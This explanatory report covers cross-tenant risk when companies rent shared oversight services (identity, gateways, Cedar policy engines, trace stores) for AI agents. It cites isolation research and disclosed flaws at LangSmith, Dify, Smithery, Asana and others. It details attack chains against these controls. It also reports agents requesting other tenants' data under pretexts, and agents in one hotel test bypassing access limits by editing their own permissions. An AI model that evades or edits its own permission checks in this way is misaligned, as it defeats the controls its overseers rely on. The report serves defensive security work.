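# Cross-tenant risk when many customers' AI agents share oversight infrastructure

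## What does it mean for many customers' AI agents to share oversight?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or changing records. Companies that give agents access to their own systems usually add software that records what the agents do and blocks some of their actions. Many companies now rent this software from a supplier that runs it for many customers at once. Each customer, with its data, settings and agents, is a tenant of the service. Serving many tenants from one running service is called multi-tenancy, and most cloud software works this way.

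A shared oversight service watches, records, authorises or restricts the agents of many tenants. Cross-tenant risk is the possibility that a fault, intrusion or mistake in such a service will affect tenants who had no part in it. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had already registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management service, which launched in May.

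The reason to keep oversight outside the agent is that a rule in the agent's instructions is only text, which the model may misread or be persuaded to ignore. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its report *Reimagine 2026*. The report advises companies to set security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules", according to Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. AWS sells such limits, but the advice still seems sound. It doesn't imply that a company should share those limits with anyone else. A company could run the same checks on its own machines, and using a supplier mostly saves it the work of building and maintaining them.

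### One refund, from request to record

Suppose a bank uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that the bank charged the same $40 fee twice. The agent finds the second charge in the account and proposes to refund $40. The bank rents all of its oversight from outside suppliers, and an airline with quite different agents rents the same services.

The agent first presents a credential, and an identity service confirms that the request comes from the bank's complaints agent. The service stores a register of the bank's agents, who owns them and what they may access. Its administrators can widen or revoke an agent's access. The service doesn't decide whether the $40 refund should go ahead. In *Faramesh*, a design for a system that authorises agents' actions, Fatmi (2026) says that identity management governs who may act, while something else has to decide whether a specific action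 may run.

The request then reaches a gateway, a server through which an agent's calls to models or tools pass. The gateway receives the whole request, including the account number, the amount and any reason the agent attached. It often holds the keys for the tools too, so the agent never has the key to the bank's payment system. It can also rewrite requests and replies. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* (2026) describes a set-up in which a small program at the gateway swaps the agent's token for one tenant's credentials and adds context to the request. A second program filters the reply. The gateway rewrites the request before it is checked against the rules, so if it attaches the wrong tenant's credentials, the check relies on them.

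The policy engine makes that check, using written rules to decide whether to allow a proposed action. Cedar is AWS's open-source language for writing such rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that allows one named user, John, to process refunds of up to $500. An engine that uses Cedar refuses every request by default and allows one only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

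Say the bank has a permit rule for refunds under $500 and a forbid rule for frozen accounts. The $40 refund to an ordinary account matches the permit rule and goes through. A $700 refund to the same account matches neither rule, so the engine denies it. A $40 refund to a frozen account matches both, and the engine denies it because the forbid rule overrides the permit rule.

The AWS example contains a small error. The requirement in English allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. This shows that a policy engine enforces a rule as written, even when the rule differs from what was intended.

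The engine stores the bank's rules and sometimes much more. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can now write rules that depend on what has already happened in a session, such as requiring an approval before a transfer or keeping total refunds under a budget. Rules can also use a score from a separate filter that looks for attempts to manipulate the agent. Rules like these need a history of the agent's actions as well as the current request. The service also logs every decision. The engine controls only whether each action is allowed, but that is still considerable power over the agent.

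The enforcement point is where that decision takes effect. In AWS's product, the gateway also does this job, either passing the call on to the payment system or stopping it. The money moves inside the bank, so the oversight service can prevent a refund but cannot reverse one itself.

All of this assumes that the agent has no other route to the payment system. Fatmi proposes making the tool require proof of approval. In a test on a single workstation, the tool rejected all 10,000 direct calls that arrived without it. The same paper reports "coverage" of 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on, which by its own definition means that about 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to probes that the test injected on purpose, but that doesn't really reconcile the two figures. Requiring proof at the tool still seems right in principle, although the measurement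 is shaky.

The last part is the trace, the stored record of what the agent did. LangChain's *observability concepts*, part of the manual for its monitoring platform LangSmith, describes the usual structure. Each unit of work, such as one call to a model or a tool, is a "run", and all the runs for a single operation make up a trace. The refund might produce four runs: the model reads the complaint, a tool fetches the account history, another tool issues the refund, and the model writes a reply. With common agent frameworks, LangSmith automatically captures the inputs and outputs of each step.

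The trace would contain the customer's complaint in their own words and whatever the account lookup returned. It only records a refund and can't stop one, but it may well be the most revealing part of the chain. The hosted version of LangSmith keeps traces for up to 180 days. LangChain's *administration overview* adds that some metadata may stay indefinitely, and that anything a customer copies into a dataset for later testing has no expiry date. Users with the right permissions can delete traces or attach scores to them, which changes the evidence available to anyone who investigates the refund later.

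Before any of this everyday traffic, an administrator at the bank used the control plane to register the agent, connect the gateway and set the $500 limit. The control plane is the part of a service that sets configuration, identities and rules. Unlike a change to a single request, a change there affects every refund from then on. Suppliers use the term more loosely; Microsoft, for example, calls all of Agent 365 a control plane.

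### What companies can rent in late 2026

The services on offer fall into roughly four kinds, though suppliers like to bundle them.

Hosted policy services run the policy engine. AWS's version, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, became generally available on 3 March 2026. Security teams can write rules in ordinary English, which the service converts into Cedar, without changing the agent's code (AWS, 2026, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). On 1 December AWS opened a preview of a second service, Greenlight, which blocks tool calls that break a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Greenlight relies on automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements. It also looks for gaps and conflicts in a customer's rules, including combinations of access that could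 allow an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, AWS says a company needs to test each rule only once because a proof covers every situation. That would be a real improvement over testing scenarios one at a time. But the proof can't show whether the rule matches what the company intended. If the bank meant to include refunds of exactly $500 but wrote a rule that left them out, the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. It also wouldn't show whether the supplier keeps the bank's rules separate from the airline's.

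Gateways carry the traffic between agents and their tools. AWS says its AgentCore Gateway manages how agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Customers of AgentCore Policy also use the gateway, because the policy engine checks only requests that pass through the gateway.

Monitoring and evaluation platforms such as LangSmith collect traces and help developers understand them. Automatic graders score an agent's work on live traces or saved datasets. These platforms mostly examine what agents have already done, so a company's agents could keep working as usual if the platform went down for an afternoon.

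Agent identity services issue and manage agents' credentials. Microsoft's is Entra Agent ID, which it ties closely to Agent 365. In November Microsoft extended it in preview to agents on other companies' platforms, including Salesforce, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's AgentCore, with the rollout due to finish in December. Administrators can apply access policies to each agent and revoke its access. Agent 365 also does some monitoring on supported platforms, showing what someone asked an agent to do, which tools and models the agent called, and whether it succeeded.

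Because of that expansion, a single refund can pass through several suppliers. Microsoft might provide the identity of the bank's agent, AWS might judge its requests, and LangChain might store its traces. The bank is then a tenant of all three suppliers, with different fellow tenants at each.

### Three things that go by the name of sharing

People use the word "shared" for arrangements with very different risks, and the suppliers' own vocabulary makes this worse.

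The bank and the airline may share a running service. The supplier operates one system, both companies send it their requests, and software inside it tracks which data belongs to whom. This is multi-tenancy in the strict sense. The tenants also share the system's capacity. LangSmith's hosted version limits how many calls each key can make per minute, whatever the customer pays, and LangChain says the limit is meant to keep the service running for all users.

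Or they may share only the software. LangChain also lets customers host LangSmith themselves, and anyone can run Cedar, since it is open source. If the bank and the airline each install the same program on their own machines, they get the same bugs and need the same patch, but they have no common database that could leak. An intruder who gets into the airline's copy gains no access to the bank's, but may learn something that helps in attacking it, which is a real but slower risk.

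Agents can also share one customer's account. The bank might run its complaints agent and a recruitment agent under the same LangSmith organisation, in separate "workspaces". If the recruitment team can read the complaints agent's traces, the bank has a privacy problem, possibly a serious one, but no other company's data is involved. Separation at this level can be weak by default. Only LangSmith's Enterprise plan lets a company give users different roles in a workspace, and on the other plans everyone is an administrator.

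The confusion is partly historical. LangChain used to call its workspaces "tenants", and some of its code still does, so a "cross-tenant" bug there could involve two departments of one firm. Microsoft uses the word differently. The "multi-tenant agent management" it announced in November lets enterprises and partners manage agents across all their tenants from one place. A large enterprise with several Microsoft tenants is still one customer managing its own agents. But a partner that manages agents for many clients can reach many separate companies from the same console, and so could anyone who took it over. It therefore helps to check whether a claim about tenants refers to a boundary between organisations or one inside a single organisation.

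### Exposure, unauthorised change and loss of service

The bank could suffer three kinds of harm, which security engineers usually classify as losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker can cause any of them, but so can a programming error or a careless update.

Data exposure means that someone outside the bank reads the bank's data. The traces are an obvious concern because they contain complaints and account histories. The bank's rules are also sensitive, since they show which refunds go through without further questions. Exposure of the keys in the gateway is worse, because whoever reads a key may be able to use it.

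Unauthorised change means somebody outside the bank alters its rules, identities, requests or records. They might raise the $500 limit, restore access for an agent the bank had shut off, or delete the record of a refund. This can be harder to notice than a leak because the agent keeps working, the policy engine keeps approving requests, and the logs show permitted actions.

Loss of service means that the oversight stops working when the agents need it. A system designed to fail closed blocks actions when the check is unavailable, and one designed to fail open lets them through. Fatmi's design fails closed, and it denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop. Cedar by default refuses a request that reaches the engine and matches no rule, but that default doesn't cover an engine that fails to respond. If the shared engine goes down, the bank will either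 have a queue of unpaid refunds or issue refunds without checks, and the airline will have a similar problem at the same time.

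## How does a shared service keep its customers apart?

The bank and the airline send their requests to the same services, so the supplier has to stop each from reading or changing what belongs to the other. Suppliers normally do this in several layers, and some have got it wrong. Each layer relies mainly on one check and gives little protection without it.

### Separate and pooled resources

Cloud engineers call the basic options silo, pool and bridge. In a silo, each tenant has its own resources, such as a database server that holds only the bank's traces. In a pool, all tenants' records sit in the same tables, and a column shows which tenant owns each row. A bridge combines the two. For example, AWS's *The bridge model* describes a service in which all tenants share one web front end but each has its own application and storage behind it. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* (2020)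 described these options for cloud software in general, and AWS's *Agent deployment models* now applies the same labels to AI agents.

According to AWS, isolation and cost are both highest in a silo and lowest in a pool. For PostgreSQL, an open-source database, AWS's *Decision matrix* lists two quite different versions of a "bridge": a separate database for each tenant on one server, and a separate set of tables for each tenant inside one database. With the first, a supplier could truthfully tell the bank that it has "its own database" while running the airline's database on the same server.

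A service can also isolate computing more strictly than data. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes a demonstration system for clinics and hospitals. Clinics on the same price plan keep their documents in common storage, but each agent session runs in its own small virtual machine.

Even a silo needs access checks, because the tenants usually share the component that sends the bank's requests to the bank's database. If each database accepts only its own tenant's credentials, a routing mistake produces an error. If it accepts the supplier's general credential, the same mistake can show the bank the airline's records.

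### A tenant identifier on every request

In a pool, every component must be able to identify which tenant a request belongs to. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* describes the usual method, which is to pass the tenant's identity along with the request in a token. In the clinic demonstration, a signed token lists the clinic, the user's role and the clinic's price plan, and expires after an hour by default. Changing any of these details invalidates the signature.

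The service has to verify that signature and take the tenant's identity from the token alone. Many services instead let the caller name a tenant, and then check that the caller may act for it. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that this is unsafe with agents. An ordinary program's requests are set by its code, but an AI model's requests depend partly on the text it is given, some of which an outsider may have written. If the agent is allowed to act for several tenants, the check passes whichever of them the model names.

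The test used hotel-management software, with eight model configurations and 373 trials. The agent's user had access to three hotels but was working on one. In 41 trials of the conventional design, the user asked for another hotel's figures on a plausible business pretext. The agent requested them from the tool in 26 of those trials, and the tool supplied them every time. Because the user was entitled to see the figures, no data leaked between unrelated customers. But the same behavior is a problem for a partner firm that manages agents for many clients, where work on one client's account shouldn't bring up another's records.

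When the researchers removed the hotel from the tool's inputs, the tool accepted no call for another hotel. Agents bypassed the limit in 12 of 56 trials because the test set-up let them edit their own permissions. A signed token should prevent such edits.

### A filter on every query

After a service identifies the tenant, it still has to limit each database query to that tenant's rows. In a pooled table, this requires a condition in every query, called a WHERE clause, such as "only rows that belong to the bank". AWS says companies commonly enforce separation "by hoping the correct WHERE clause is implemented in every SQL statement". If a programmer forgets the clause, the query still runs, but it also returns other customers' rows.

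Queries that combine tables are especially easy to get wrong. In the hotel database, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created, so a query that filtered only the bookings would leave the guest records unfiltered. Baig and colleagues found that about two fifths of the links between tables had at least one row that crossed from one tenant to another. In the worst link, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a phone number.

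A more reliable approach is to have the database add the filter to every query. Many databases offer this as row-level security, and AWS's *Row-level security recommendations* treats it as a requirement for pooled data in PostgreSQL. The alternative is to send every query through one piece of application code that adds the filter. This also protects against forgotten filters, but any code that bypasses it can read every tenant's rows.

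The hotel system used this weaker method in production because altering the live database needed formal approval. In tests with 20 hotels in scope, a typical query took about 10 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 seconds with the filter in the database. The paper attributes the slowdown to a missing index, so other companies may not see the same gap.

The filter also has to be set to the current tenant. Services often keep database connections open and reuse them to save time. If the service doesn't reset the tenant between uses, the airline's query can run as if it came from the bank, and nothing in the query or the log will look wrong. Baig and colleagues did not reuse connections, which added 638 milliseconds to each request on their network. That was far more than they had assumed, and they now say the choice should be reconsidered.

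Search must also keep customers apart. Agents often find documents through an index that ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) warns that a shared index can return another tenant's private document, and that a shared cache can reveal whether two prompts begin the same way.

### Separate keys and limited service credentials

Suppliers can also encrypt each tenant's data under a different key. The Scale Factory, a cloud consultancy, points out that managed key services allow this without separate hardware for each customer. If a fault sends the bank's stored traces to the airline, the airline gets only encrypted text. This works only if the key service checks which tenant a request is for before allowing decryption. If the supplier's software can use every key at any time, a query that fetches the wrong traces will probably decrypt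 them too.

The same problem arises with service credentials, the keys and tokens that a service's own components use with each other. A component that holds one credential for all tenants can reach everything, so only its own code keeps the bank and the airline apart. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends that the server use the tenant's identity to get a credential that works only for that tenant. In the clinic demonstration, the credential for an agent's stored memory lasts 15 minutes and covers only that tenant's part of the memory. A request for the credential fails unless it names the clinic, the user and the price plan.

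The data store has to reject a credential issued for one customer when it is used to reach another customer's data. If a developer forgets to filter a query by customer, the query then fails and no data leaks. Some component must still be able to obtain credentials for every customer, so the supplier has less to defend, but an attacker who compromised that component could reach every customer's data.

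### A formal condition for separate decisions

Those layers mostly protect data. Fatmi adds a condition for the policy engine's decisions: no decision for one tenant may depend on the policies, actions or state of another. With the two tenants numbered 1 and 2, the formula is:

Eval(A, P₁, S₁) ⊥ P₂, S₂

Here A is the proposed action and P₁ is the first tenant's set of rules. S₁ is that tenant's state, meaning the facts its rules refer to, such as how much it has refunded today. P₂ and S₂ are the other tenant's rules and state. Eval is the engine's decision to permit, defer or deny the action, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

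The engine permits the bank's $40 refund, and if nothing changes at the bank, it must still permit the same request even if the airline bans refunds or pays out a million dollars in a morning. An engine that kept one running total for all its tenants would fail this requirement, because the airline's refunds could use up the bank's refund budget. An engine that saved its decisions under the action alone could also fail, by giving the bank a decision based on the airline's rules. Fatmi allows the service to reuse a saved decision only if the action, rules and state all match.

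This is a good condition for a policy engine, but it covers only the engine's decisions, not who can read what. If the airline could read all of the bank's rules and traces, no decision would change and the condition would still hold. It also assumes that the service has matched the request to the right tenant. If the bank's refund arrives under the airline's name, the engine will apply the airline's rules to it, regardless of the bank's rules.

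The operator is missing too. A supplier's employee who raised the bank's limit from $500 to $5,000 would be changing P₁, and the bank's decisions are supposed to depend on P₁. Fatmi doesn't count privileged human operators among the trusted parts of the system, but preventing misuse by them is explicitly not a goal of the design. (Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from a machine's operator, tackles part of this problem.)

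The condition also doesn't cover shared code or shared secrets. Both tenants rely on the same Eval, so a bug could give both wrong decisions without making either depend on the other. In Fatmi's design, tools act only on a signed approval. If a supplier used one signing key for both tenants, anyone who stole it could forge approvals for both without involving the engine.

### Why the check belongs on the server

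In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured how much an access check affects an agent's searches. They used attribute-based access control, which compares the user's attributes, such as team or project, with the document's, and refuses access unless a rule permits it.

The two researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, created three artificial tenants called finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each. They tested four arrangements, with and without the access check, and with the agent's cycle of model calls and tool calls running either on the customer's side (the client) or on the server. In each arrangement, they ran 300 probes in which a user from one tenant searched for another's documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any passage the user had no right to see.

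The check reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero, wherever the cycle ran. Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 probes per arrangement with text meant to manipulate the model. Without the check, 80% of these leaked when the cycle ran on the client and 62% when it ran on the server, while none leaked with the check.

The high leak rates aren't surprising, because a search tool that doesn't check ownership should return any engineering documents that match a query. The rate depends on the set-up: in a separate test on synthetic search data, 52% of unchecked queries leaked. The zero rates are more useful because they show that the check worked as built, although the test used a simple stand-in for the sign-in step.

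The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the sign-in server took roughly 14 of those and finding the tenant's store took 5, while evaluating the access rule took less than one. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer, so no user would notice the check. Moving the agent's cycle to the server added a much longer delay, about 3 seconds per request.

When the system searched every tenant's documents and then removed the ones the user wasn't allowed to see, it leaked nothing, but with 50,000 passages in the index it almost never found the right one. Other tenants' passages had crowded the user's own out of the results before the filter was applied. Databases that can apply the filter during the search avoid this problem.

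The check works regardless of what the model does because it happens before the model receives any retrieved text. The server identifies the tenant from the sign-in token, removes passages that the tenant may not see, and gives the model the rest. A manipulated model can write any search and repeat everything it receives, but it can't reveal passages that the server removed. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in its input. The bank's refund limit works similarly, since the policy engine checks the amount no matter how persuasive the model's explanation is.

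A check on the client also scored zero, but only because the client used the checked search every time. A compromised client could skip the check. Putting the check on the server prevents this, but the guarantee doesn't cover a compromised server or a malicious insider at the supplier. Customers of a shared oversight service have good reason to worry about both.

A server-side check can also depend on the model if the model supplies the facts. In AWS's clinic demonstration, one rule lets clinics on the basic plan open patient records only between 8 am and 6 pm. The agent looks up the time and passes the hour to the policy engine. If the model passes the wrong hour, the engine makes the wrong decision, even though the rule is correct. Taking the time from the server's own clock would avoid this.

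### How much a clean test can prove

In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a "cross-tenant leakage rate" for measuring isolation. For each pair of tenants, one attacker and one victim, they write prompts designed to extract the victim's confidential information. The pair's rate is the share of prompts whose answers reveal any of that information, and the overall rate is the average across all pairs.

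The test had three tenants, for human resources, finance and research. Each could attack the other two, making six attacker-target pairs. The prompts included plain requests for salaries and budget plans. The paper reports a rate of about zero and states that no prompt succeeded, but it doesn't give the number of prompts.

This is weak evidence about shared services because each tenant had its own copy of the model and its own database, so the attacker was asking a model for documents it had never received. The measure also averages across pairs, so if one pair leaked 12% of the time and the other five never did, the overall rate would be only 2%. And because it counts only what the model reveals, a model that received another tenant's salary records but didn't include them in its answer would pass. Arceo and Narsing use the same name for a stricter measure, which counts a leak as soon as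 the search returns another tenant's passage.

Zhang and colleagues did find leaks when they tested the surrounding infrastructure. Two of 35 attempts to guess or obtain database credentials succeeded, and 2 of the 20 log entries visible to a tenant contained leaked material. These numbers are small, but shared logging is the part of their system that most resembles an oversight service, and it leaked even though the models were separate.

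Even a larger test with no leaks would leave considerable doubt. In one part of the hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues instructed the model never to retrieve another hotel's data, and it complied in all 33 trials where the user gave a business pretext. They calculate that the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. By the same method, 300 probes without a leak would lower that limit to about 1.3%. At that rate, a service handling a million queries a day would leak 13,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3.8 million probes without a leak.

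Even that calculation holds only if the probes resemble real use, and a tester who writes them by hand will mostly cover the faults they thought of. For example, a test that opens a new database connection for every request will never find a fault where a reused connection keeps the previous tenant's identity.

Better evidence comes from combining tests with an inspection of how the service works. Baig and colleagues analysed their code and found that every tool that used the database went through the filtered route. They then queried every permitted table with a real user's access rights, and no query returned another tenant's rows. They also confirmed that an unrelated set of rights returned its own rows, because a broken server that returned nothing would have passed the previous test too. They discovered that an earlier version of some of their checks had the verdict written into the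 code, so those checks could never have failed. The bank can't normally inspect a supplier's code and database, so it has to rely on what the supplier or an auditor reports.

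## How has that separation failed in AI agent platforms?

Independent researchers sometimes carry out such inspections uninvited. In 2025 and 2026 they reported a series of isolation failures, faults that let one tenant, or someone acting through it, read or change what belongs to another. Some of the affected platforms sell oversight, and others host agents or the tools agents use. At LangSmith and Dify, the main part of the service separated tenants properly, but some less prominent functions skipped the check that keeps tenants apart.

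### An internal credential at LangSmith

Besides storing traces, LangSmith hosts customers' agents. Its service credentials are signed tokens that can name one workspace, user and organisation. In November 2025 a new test version of LangSmith's agent-building tool was including one of these tokens in the data it sent to the user's browser. 0xn3va, in *Chaining service key leakage and path confusion in LangSmith (Resolved)*, gives an account of finding the token and testing what it could do. (The name is a pseudonym.)

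The token was tied to the researcher's own workspace, and LangSmith's ordinary functions showed the researcher only their own data. But some internal functions for managing hosted agents checked only that the token was genuine, not which workspace it was for. LangChain relied on a routing rule to keep outsiders away from those functions, but the rule had a gap because two components interpreted the same web address differently.

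0xn3va could use that gap to read and change agent deployments in any workspace. The deployments included many secrets for outside services. Being able to change them is at least as worrying as being able to read them, since someone who could edit the bank's agent wouldn't need to trick it. 0xn3va doesn't say how many customers were affected, but "any workspace" presumably covers every customer with an agent on the hosted service.

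LangChain fixed the flaw on 30 November 2025, the day it received the report, and found no evidence of misuse. It stopped sending out the token and blocked the requests that had bypassed the routing rule. It also changed a default under which many functions accepted a general-purpose token from any component. The last change is probably the most valuable, because it limits the damage from a leaked token however an attacker obtains it. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, had a similar problem in 2025 with internal credentials called actor tokens.

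### Running an agent as someone else

The same researcher, 0xn3va, reported another LangSmith flaw on 6 February 2026. *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* explains that one application hosts the agents of everyone who uses Agent Builder, a tool for creating agents without writing code. The application therefore has to track which user each agent is working for.

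The server correctly took this identity from the user's sign-in, but then stored it alongside settings the user had supplied, without rejecting settings it didn't expect. A later clean-up step altered the stored data so that the user's entry could replace the server's. Two further mistakes made this useful to an attacker: the agent renewed expired credentials without verifying their signatures, and users could reassign their own agents to someone else.

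An attacker who combined these faults could run an agent as another person and use every outside service that person had connected, such as Slack, Gmail, Google Calendar or GitHub. The victim didn't have to click on anything. In a test on a victim account created for the purpose, the agent read the account's Slack messages. Connections belonged to the user, not to a particular agent, so an attacker could get into the email of someone who had only built a calendar agent, if that person had connected their email.

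The attacker needed the victim's user and tenant identifiers, so the flaw worked on one chosen person at a time, whereas the service credential gave access to all the deployments at once. But the impersonation would have been hard to detect in later checks, because the agent's requests carried a valid credential for the victim. A policy engine would have judged them by the victim's permissions, and a log would probably have shown the victim's name.

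LangChain again fixed the flaw on the day of the report and found no evidence of misuse. LangSmith has also had a separate account-takeover flaw, CVE-2026-25750. (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

### Dify's tracing settings

Dify is an open-source platform for building chatbots and other AI applications. Companies can run it themselves or use Dify Cloud, where many customers share one running service and anyone can open a free account. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes four flaws in Dify, three of which crossed tenant boundaries on Dify Cloud. Both researchers work at the security company Zafran.

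The worst flaw was in the settings for tracing. A customer can have Dify send an application's traces to an outside monitoring service, such as LangSmith, by entering the details of an account there. Dify didn't check whether the person entering those details belonged to the company that owned the application, so a stranger could enter their own account and receive a copy of every later message and reply. This worked for any application the stranger could use as an ordinary visitor, including all the public ones.

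If the bank's complaints chatbot ran on Dify Cloud, an attacker could get copies of its traces through a feature designed to send them, without breaking into the stored traces. The chatbot would go on answering customers as usual.

Shani and Zaban write in their summary that attackers could read these conversations "without authentication", but the attack in their technical description requires a Dify login. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41947*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, reconciles the two by explaining that an attacker needed an account with editing rights, which anyone could get on Dify Cloud by signing up.

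The flaw with the highest severity score, 9.4 out of 10, was less harmful in practice than the tracing flaw, which scored 9.1. It involved an internal service that runs plugins. Someone who wasn't logged in could reach that service and name another tenant in the request. Most of the service's functions were unreachable this way, and Shani and Zaban say that the flaw mainly exposed performance data. They still call it a fundamental design flaw, since any function that Dify added later might be exposed too. That seems fair, but a customer who went by the scores would have worried about this flaw before the more harmful tracing flaw.

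The remaining cross-tenant flaw affected uploaded documents. Dify normally protects files with signed links that expire after five minutes by default. Its preview function skipped this protection and showed the first 3,000 characters of any document to any account holder who had the document's identifier. These identifiers are long and random, so an attacker would have had to obtain one rather than guess it.

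The fourth flaw let one user of an application get the chatbot to read out a file that another user had uploaded, again if they had the file's identifier. Dify did check the tenant here, so the bank's files would have stayed within the bank's application, but one customer of the bank could still have read another customer's payslip.

Apart from the four flaws, Dify used a PDF reader with a security fault for about 18 months after the fault became public. Such a fault is risky in software that opens strangers' files on shared servers, however good the tenant checks are.

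Dify took much longer than LangChain to finish its repairs. Zafran made its first report on 14 December 2025. On 19 May 2026, Dify released a version that fixed the tracing flaw but only partly fixed the plugin flaw, and it released the complete fix on 25 June. These are software release dates, and Dify may have repaired its own cloud service on different days.

Shani and Zaban don't say whether anyone misused the flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41947*, the main catalogue entry for the tracing flaw, listed only a proof of concept as of 2 June. The number of exposed tenants is also unknown. Zafran's figure of more than a million applications covers all of Dify, not just the shared cloud service.

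### One key to Smithery's tool servers

Smithery hosts tool servers, programs that connect agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Customers supply the code, and Smithery builds and runs it. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked credentials, found that Smithery's build system accepted a setting that pointed outside the customer's files. This exposed a file on the build machine that contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud provider where Smithery ran the servers.

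Smithery's build system needed that credential only to store packaged software, but Fly.io uses the same type of credential for storage and for controlling running machines, and this one allowed both. GitGuardian used it to list 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted tool servers and some of which were part of Smithery's own infrastructure. The credential also allowed its holder to run any code on these applications. On one server, the researchers recorded the incoming traffic and found a client's key for an outside service.

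Fly.io runs applications in separate virtual machines, so one tenant's server couldn't simply read another's memory. That separation didn't help, because the stolen credential controlled every tenant's machines.

The 3,243 applications are not a count of tenants, because one customer may have had several servers and many people may have sent their keys to the same one. GitGuardian thinks an attacker could have collected the secrets of thousands of clients, but this is an estimate, since the researchers sampled the traffic of one server.

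GitGuardian reported the flaw to Smithery on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence of misuse and published its account on 15 October. *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) also reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### An unconfirmed report about Atlassian Rovo

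Rovo is an AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes the workplace products Jira and Confluence. In September 2026 a pseudonymous Reddit user reported that simple configuration mistakes had left Rovo sessions open to other users and tenants, so that an outsider could find a session, enter it and run code inside it. If this is right, it may be the most serious of these failures, because Rovo can search a company's documents and the outside services connected to it.

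The evidence is thin, though. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) is largely a machine-generated summary of the Reddit post, so it doesn't count as a second source. It rates the severity as critical but gives no number of affected tenants, no fix date and no information about misuse. It advises against using Rovo for sensitive work because it has no information about a fix.

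Atlassian doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the September report. In *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, its chief information security officer, Cross, tells customers that they can "confidently embrace Rovo AI", but this is a general assurance attached to a white paper and neither confirms nor rebuts the specific claim. For now, the report remains an allegation, which Atlassian could settle quite easily.

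### Asana's month of exposure

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a tool server that let AI products such as ChatGPT query its customers' projects. A bug, apparently present from the start, could show one company's data to users at another, even without an attack. On 4 June, Asana discovered the bug and took the server offline.

In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information. It said the exposure was limited to users of the new server, and to projects, tasks and other items within a user's permissions. It also said that no hack was involved and that it had fixed the fault in its code. Asana hasn't publicly explained the fault, though it promised customers a fuller report on request.

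Asana's is the only cross-tenant case with a count of affected customers. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana put the number at roughly 1,000. That is less than 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers, mainly because the notice went only to companies where someone had used the new server.

There was no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data, but Asana asked customers to check what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs. In an accidental leak, the people who received the wrong data are best placed to notice, but they may have taken it for their own or never read it closely. An AI model might also have included it in a summary, where a stray task from another company would be hard to spot.

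Asana's record on transparency is more mixed than UpGuard's praise suggests. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status updates, shows that Asana described the server as "undergoing maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. It notified affected customers that same day, 12 days after discovering the bug. Asana was right to take the server down at once, which prevented further exposure, but customers who relied on the status page had no reason to start checking their data. The server returned on 17 June, and Asana left each customer to reconnect by hand.

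### Flaws that stayed inside one customer

Some widely reported flaws let one agent take over others, but only within the same company. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Amazon's starter toolkit for deploying agents on AgentCore gave each new agent permissions covering the customer's whole AWS account.

Someone who compromised one agent could run the others, read or alter their memories, download their code, and use their code-execution tools. Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode". The access is limited to agents in the same account. If the bank used the toolkit, a compromised recruitment agent could tamper with the complaints agent, but neither could reach the airline's agents in the airline's account.

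Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing. It also told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 mentions no change to the defaults. That leaves each customer to fix the problem, and some will still use the default roles in production.

Google's chatbot platform, Dialogflow CX, had a fault with a similar reach. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), Varonis researchers found that custom code from all the agents in one project ran in a shared environment, which had excessive privileges and files that the code could overwrite. Anyone with permission to edit one agent could potentially control the others, collect their chat logs and steal credentials. A project is a unit within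 a customer's Google Cloud account, so the shared environment connected the customer's own agents.

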